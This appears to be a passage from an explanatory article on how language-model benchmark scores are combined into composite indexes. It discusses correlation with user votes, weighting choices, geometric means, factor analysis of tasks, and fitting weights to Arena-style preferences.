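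HelpSteer3 also tests judging, but its correct answers come from people's preferences. It still predicted votes less well than AlignEval, whose correct answers come from a model. Liu and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer3's prompts were less carefully chosen.

### Does averaging help among strong models?

Among the ten models that voters ranked highest, IFEval's correlation with votes was only 0.41. The published scores also make it possible to calculate how the averages do on those ten:

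| Second benchmark | Alone, top ten | Averaged with IFEval, top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| AlignEval, Claude's labels | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| MixEval | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Four of the six averages beat IFEval alone, by wider margins than across all 23 models. This is encouraging for buyers, but only the average with GPT-4o as judge has a correlation clearly above 0.65, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with ten models. Because it is one of six averages tried, this result is weaker evidence than it would be from a single planned test.

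The best partner for IFEval also depends on the models. MixEval lowered the correlation across all 23 but raised it among the top ten.

### What public indexes combine

A composite index averages the scores or ranks of several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the independent IFBench leaderboard, publishes one called the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 5.0.1 from November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

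| Category | Test | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long business projects) | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across office software) | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (research physics) | 10% |
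| General | AA-Omniscience (knowledge and avoiding false answers) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% |

IFBench was in the index from August 2025 until June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it "due to saturation", meaning it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The company still runs IFBench on new models but reports the result separately.

IFBench's small effect on the index explains its removal. The six closely matched models on the Inkling-Small card were 3.6 points apart on IFBench. If the test had a weight of 10%, it could separate them by at most 0.36 points on the index. In June, the two leading available models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were one point apart on the index.

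Some of the remaining tests do penalise broken requirements. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone, however much of the rest it completed. On GDP.pdf, a response must meet every criterion in a rubric. These rules are closer to joint success than IFBench's because they cover the work itself. But programs and judge models do all the grading, so the index doesn't directly measure what users think.

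Artificial Analysis considers its index more useful than any other single measure for comparing models, but warns that it may not suit every purpose. Between January and November 2026, the company released nine versions of the index, some with new tests and weights and others with small corrections. A study of how well the index predicts users' judgments could therefore be out of date within months.

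*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists IFEval and WildBench among the datasets its software can run, along with knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. Its general leaderboard is HELM Capabilities. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have looked after the project since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations. If the leading models get similar scores on one of the existing tests, HELM can't replace it with a harder one.

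### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose an index has two parts, constraint satisfaction and response quality. Model A scores 90 for the first and 60 for the second, and model B scores 80 and 75. If *w* is the weight on constraint satisfaction, then

A = 90*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 30*w*

B = 80*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 + 5*w*

A leads only if 25*w* is more than 15, which means that constraint satisfaction must get more than 60% of the weight.

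| Weight on constraint satisfaction | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 66 | 76 |
| 50% | 75 | 77.5 |
| 60% | 78 | 78 |
| 80% | 84 | 79 |

A publisher can therefore change which model ranks first by changing only the benchmark weights. The scores alone can't determine the right weights, because those depend on what users need.

Tests with equal weights can also differ in how much they affect a ranking, because a test on which all models score about the same has little effect on their order. HELM's specialised leaderboards often rank models by a plain mean, as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) does with seven Arabic tests. For its leaderboard on very long inputs, Stanford CRFM averaged five tests equally. Scores for summarising novels ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tests ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, so the question-answering test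 could move a model's mean about five times as far. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summarising score but came eighth of 11 models overall.

### What an average hides

In an ordinary average, a high score in one category can offset a very low score in another. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total, but it would be a worse choice for an office that wants help with reports and a better one for a physics laboratory.

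A geometric mean penalises this kind of imbalance. With two scores, it is the square root of their product:

G = √(*x* × *y*)

A model with scores of 100 and 50 has the same ordinary average as one with scores of 75 and 75, but the balanced model has the higher geometric mean, 75 compared with 70.7. In the earlier example with equal weights, using the geometric mean increases B's lead over A from 2.5 points to 4.0. The geometric mean is zero if either score is zero, so a model that always met the constraints but never answered the request would score zero.

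The geometric mean still needs weights. In a weighted version, A would overtake B once constraint satisfaction had more than about 65% of the weight, instead of 60%. Like any combination of separate totals, the geometric mean also can't show how often the same response succeeds on every measure.

### How many abilities does an index measure?

An index with many tests doesn't necessarily measure many abilities. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis to find out how much the tasks overlapped. Psychologists developed this method to look for a few underlying abilities behind many test scores. It treats model *i*'s standardised score on task *j* as

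*p*<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>j1</sub>θ<sub>i1</sub> + λ<sub>j2</sub>θ<sub>i2</sub> + … + ε<sub>ij</sub>

Each θ is the model's level on one underlying factor, each λ (a loading) measures how much the task depends on that factor, and ε is the part of the score specific to the task. The method fits the loadings to the correlations between tasks. For example, a test of spotting duplicate questions had a loading of 0.86 on the first factor, so that factor accounts for 0.86², or 74%, of the variation in the test's scores.

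Eight factors were enough to explain at least 62% of the variation on every task. The researchers named them after the tasks with the highest loadings:

- general language understanding
- fine-grained inference and bias
- reading long documents
- instruction following and generation
- specialist knowledge
- social and ethical judgment
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

Some tasks added almost nothing, because the others already predicted their results. These included two tests of whether a text is positive or negative.

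A plain average of all 44 tasks gives the most weight to whichever ability has the most tests. Nine tasks had loadings of at least 0.78 on general language understanding, while only one had a loading above 0.42 on graduate-level reasoning. Adding another reading test to the average increases the weight on reading without measuring anything new.

The number of factors, eight, depends on the tasks and on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors, so it doesn't describe language models in general. Within this dataset it was fairly stable. All eight factors reappeared when the researchers left out 30% of the models, but some merged when they allowed only six or seven. The factors' names are even less exact. For example, the instruction-following factor includes a task from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, a very different task from counting words.

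Maimon and colleagues also compared their results with Arena ratings for the 13 models that appeared in both.

| Measure | Rank correlation with Arena |
| --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) | about 0.97 |
| Average of the task scores | about 0.86 |
| Average of the eight factors | 0.73 |

Here the average did worse than the best single task. But the researchers found that task by comparing many tasks with the votes, so some of its lead is probably luck. Thirteen models are also too few to tell whether the two averages really differ, since the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

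Averaging the factors equally gives graduate-level reasoning as much weight as general language understanding, even though Arena ratings tracked language understanding much more closely. Maimon and colleagues think voters often can't check precision or difficult reasoning, and reward instruction following only when their prompts call for it. If they are right, an equal average could predict votes poorly and still be a good guide to abilities that some users need.

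### The case for separate scores

Zhou and Shbita argue that a single score can rank models but gives little help in understanding or improving them. In one of their two case studies, a model turns a written description into a sequence diagram, a chart of the messages that pass between parts of a system. A description can have several correct diagrams, so two judge models graded each generated diagram on criteria such as syntax, logic and completeness. The overall score weighted every criterion equally and averaged the two judges' grades.

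Changing the prompt raised the logic score from 67.71 to 80.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.90 to 73.90 for Granite 3.3 8B, but the overall score fell for both models. With equal weights, the other criteria together must have lost more than logic gained, which was 12.87 points for Llama and 15 for Granite. Zhou and Shbita suggest that completeness may have suffered.

A developer who saw only the overall score would have abandoned the new prompt. With the separate scores, the developer could keep the better logic and work on what got worse. A user might also prefer the new diagrams if a missing step is easier to notice and fix than a wrong one.

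Zhou and Shbita also recommend that benchmark designers state what their benchmarks leave out and use programs to check anything that has a definite answer. In the diagram task, a program can test whether the syntax is valid, so the judges have fewer decisions to make.

Even with separate scores, a buyer choosing one model must still decide how much weight to give logic versus completeness, and may do so less carefully than the publisher of an index would. A long list of scores also makes it easier for a developer to advertise only the best one. Publishing the total with its parts, as Artificial Analysis does, partly avoids both problems.

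### Fitting the weights to users' judgments

Instead of choosing weights, researchers could estimate them from votes. The method resembles Arena's style control, with differences in benchmark scores in place of differences in style. For models A and B with constraint satisfaction *c* and response quality *q*,

log-odds that a user prefers A = *w*<sub>1</sub>(*c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)

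A computer then finds the weights that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose they are 0.04 for constraint satisfaction and 0.08 for quality. For the two models in the earlier example, the log-odds of a user preferring A are 0.04 × 10 − 0.08 × 15 = −0.8, so about 31% of users should prefer it.

When researchers choose benchmark weights to fit user votes, a close fit to those same votes is weak evidence that the weighted average predicts user judgments. With ratings for only ten models, nine benchmark weights and a constant can usually match the ratings exactly, even if the ratings are random. More votes on the same ten models don't solve this, because they only make the ten ratings more precise. And when two benchmarks rank models almost identically, researchers can't tell from the votes which one deserves the weight, and swapping in a few different models could shift most of it from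 one to the other.

The fitted weights therefore have to predict votes on models that were not used to fit them. These test models should include whole families held out from the fitting, since models from one developer often share strengths and weaknesses, as well as models released later. They should also be close in quality, or the test will mostly consist of easy comparisons between strong and weak models. The fitted index should predict these votes better than both a plain average and IFEval alone. Liu and colleagues avoided some of the risk of overfitting by always weighting the two benchmarks equally, but they compared all ten pairs on the same 23 models.

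Even weights that pass this test may not help a developer improve one model. In *RSI Arena*, changes in overall benchmark performance were almost unrelated to changes in votes.

The weights also need testing on new users. Arena visitors mostly read the responses, whereas a company such as T-Tech passes many of them to other software that depends on their format. Suppose half of an index's users would give constraint satisfaction 80% of the weight, and the other half would give it 20%. Model A is better for the first group, scoring 84 to model B's 79, and model B is better for the second, scoring 76 to model A's 66. Weights fitted to everyone's votes might come out near 50%, which would rank model B first even though model A is better for half of the users.
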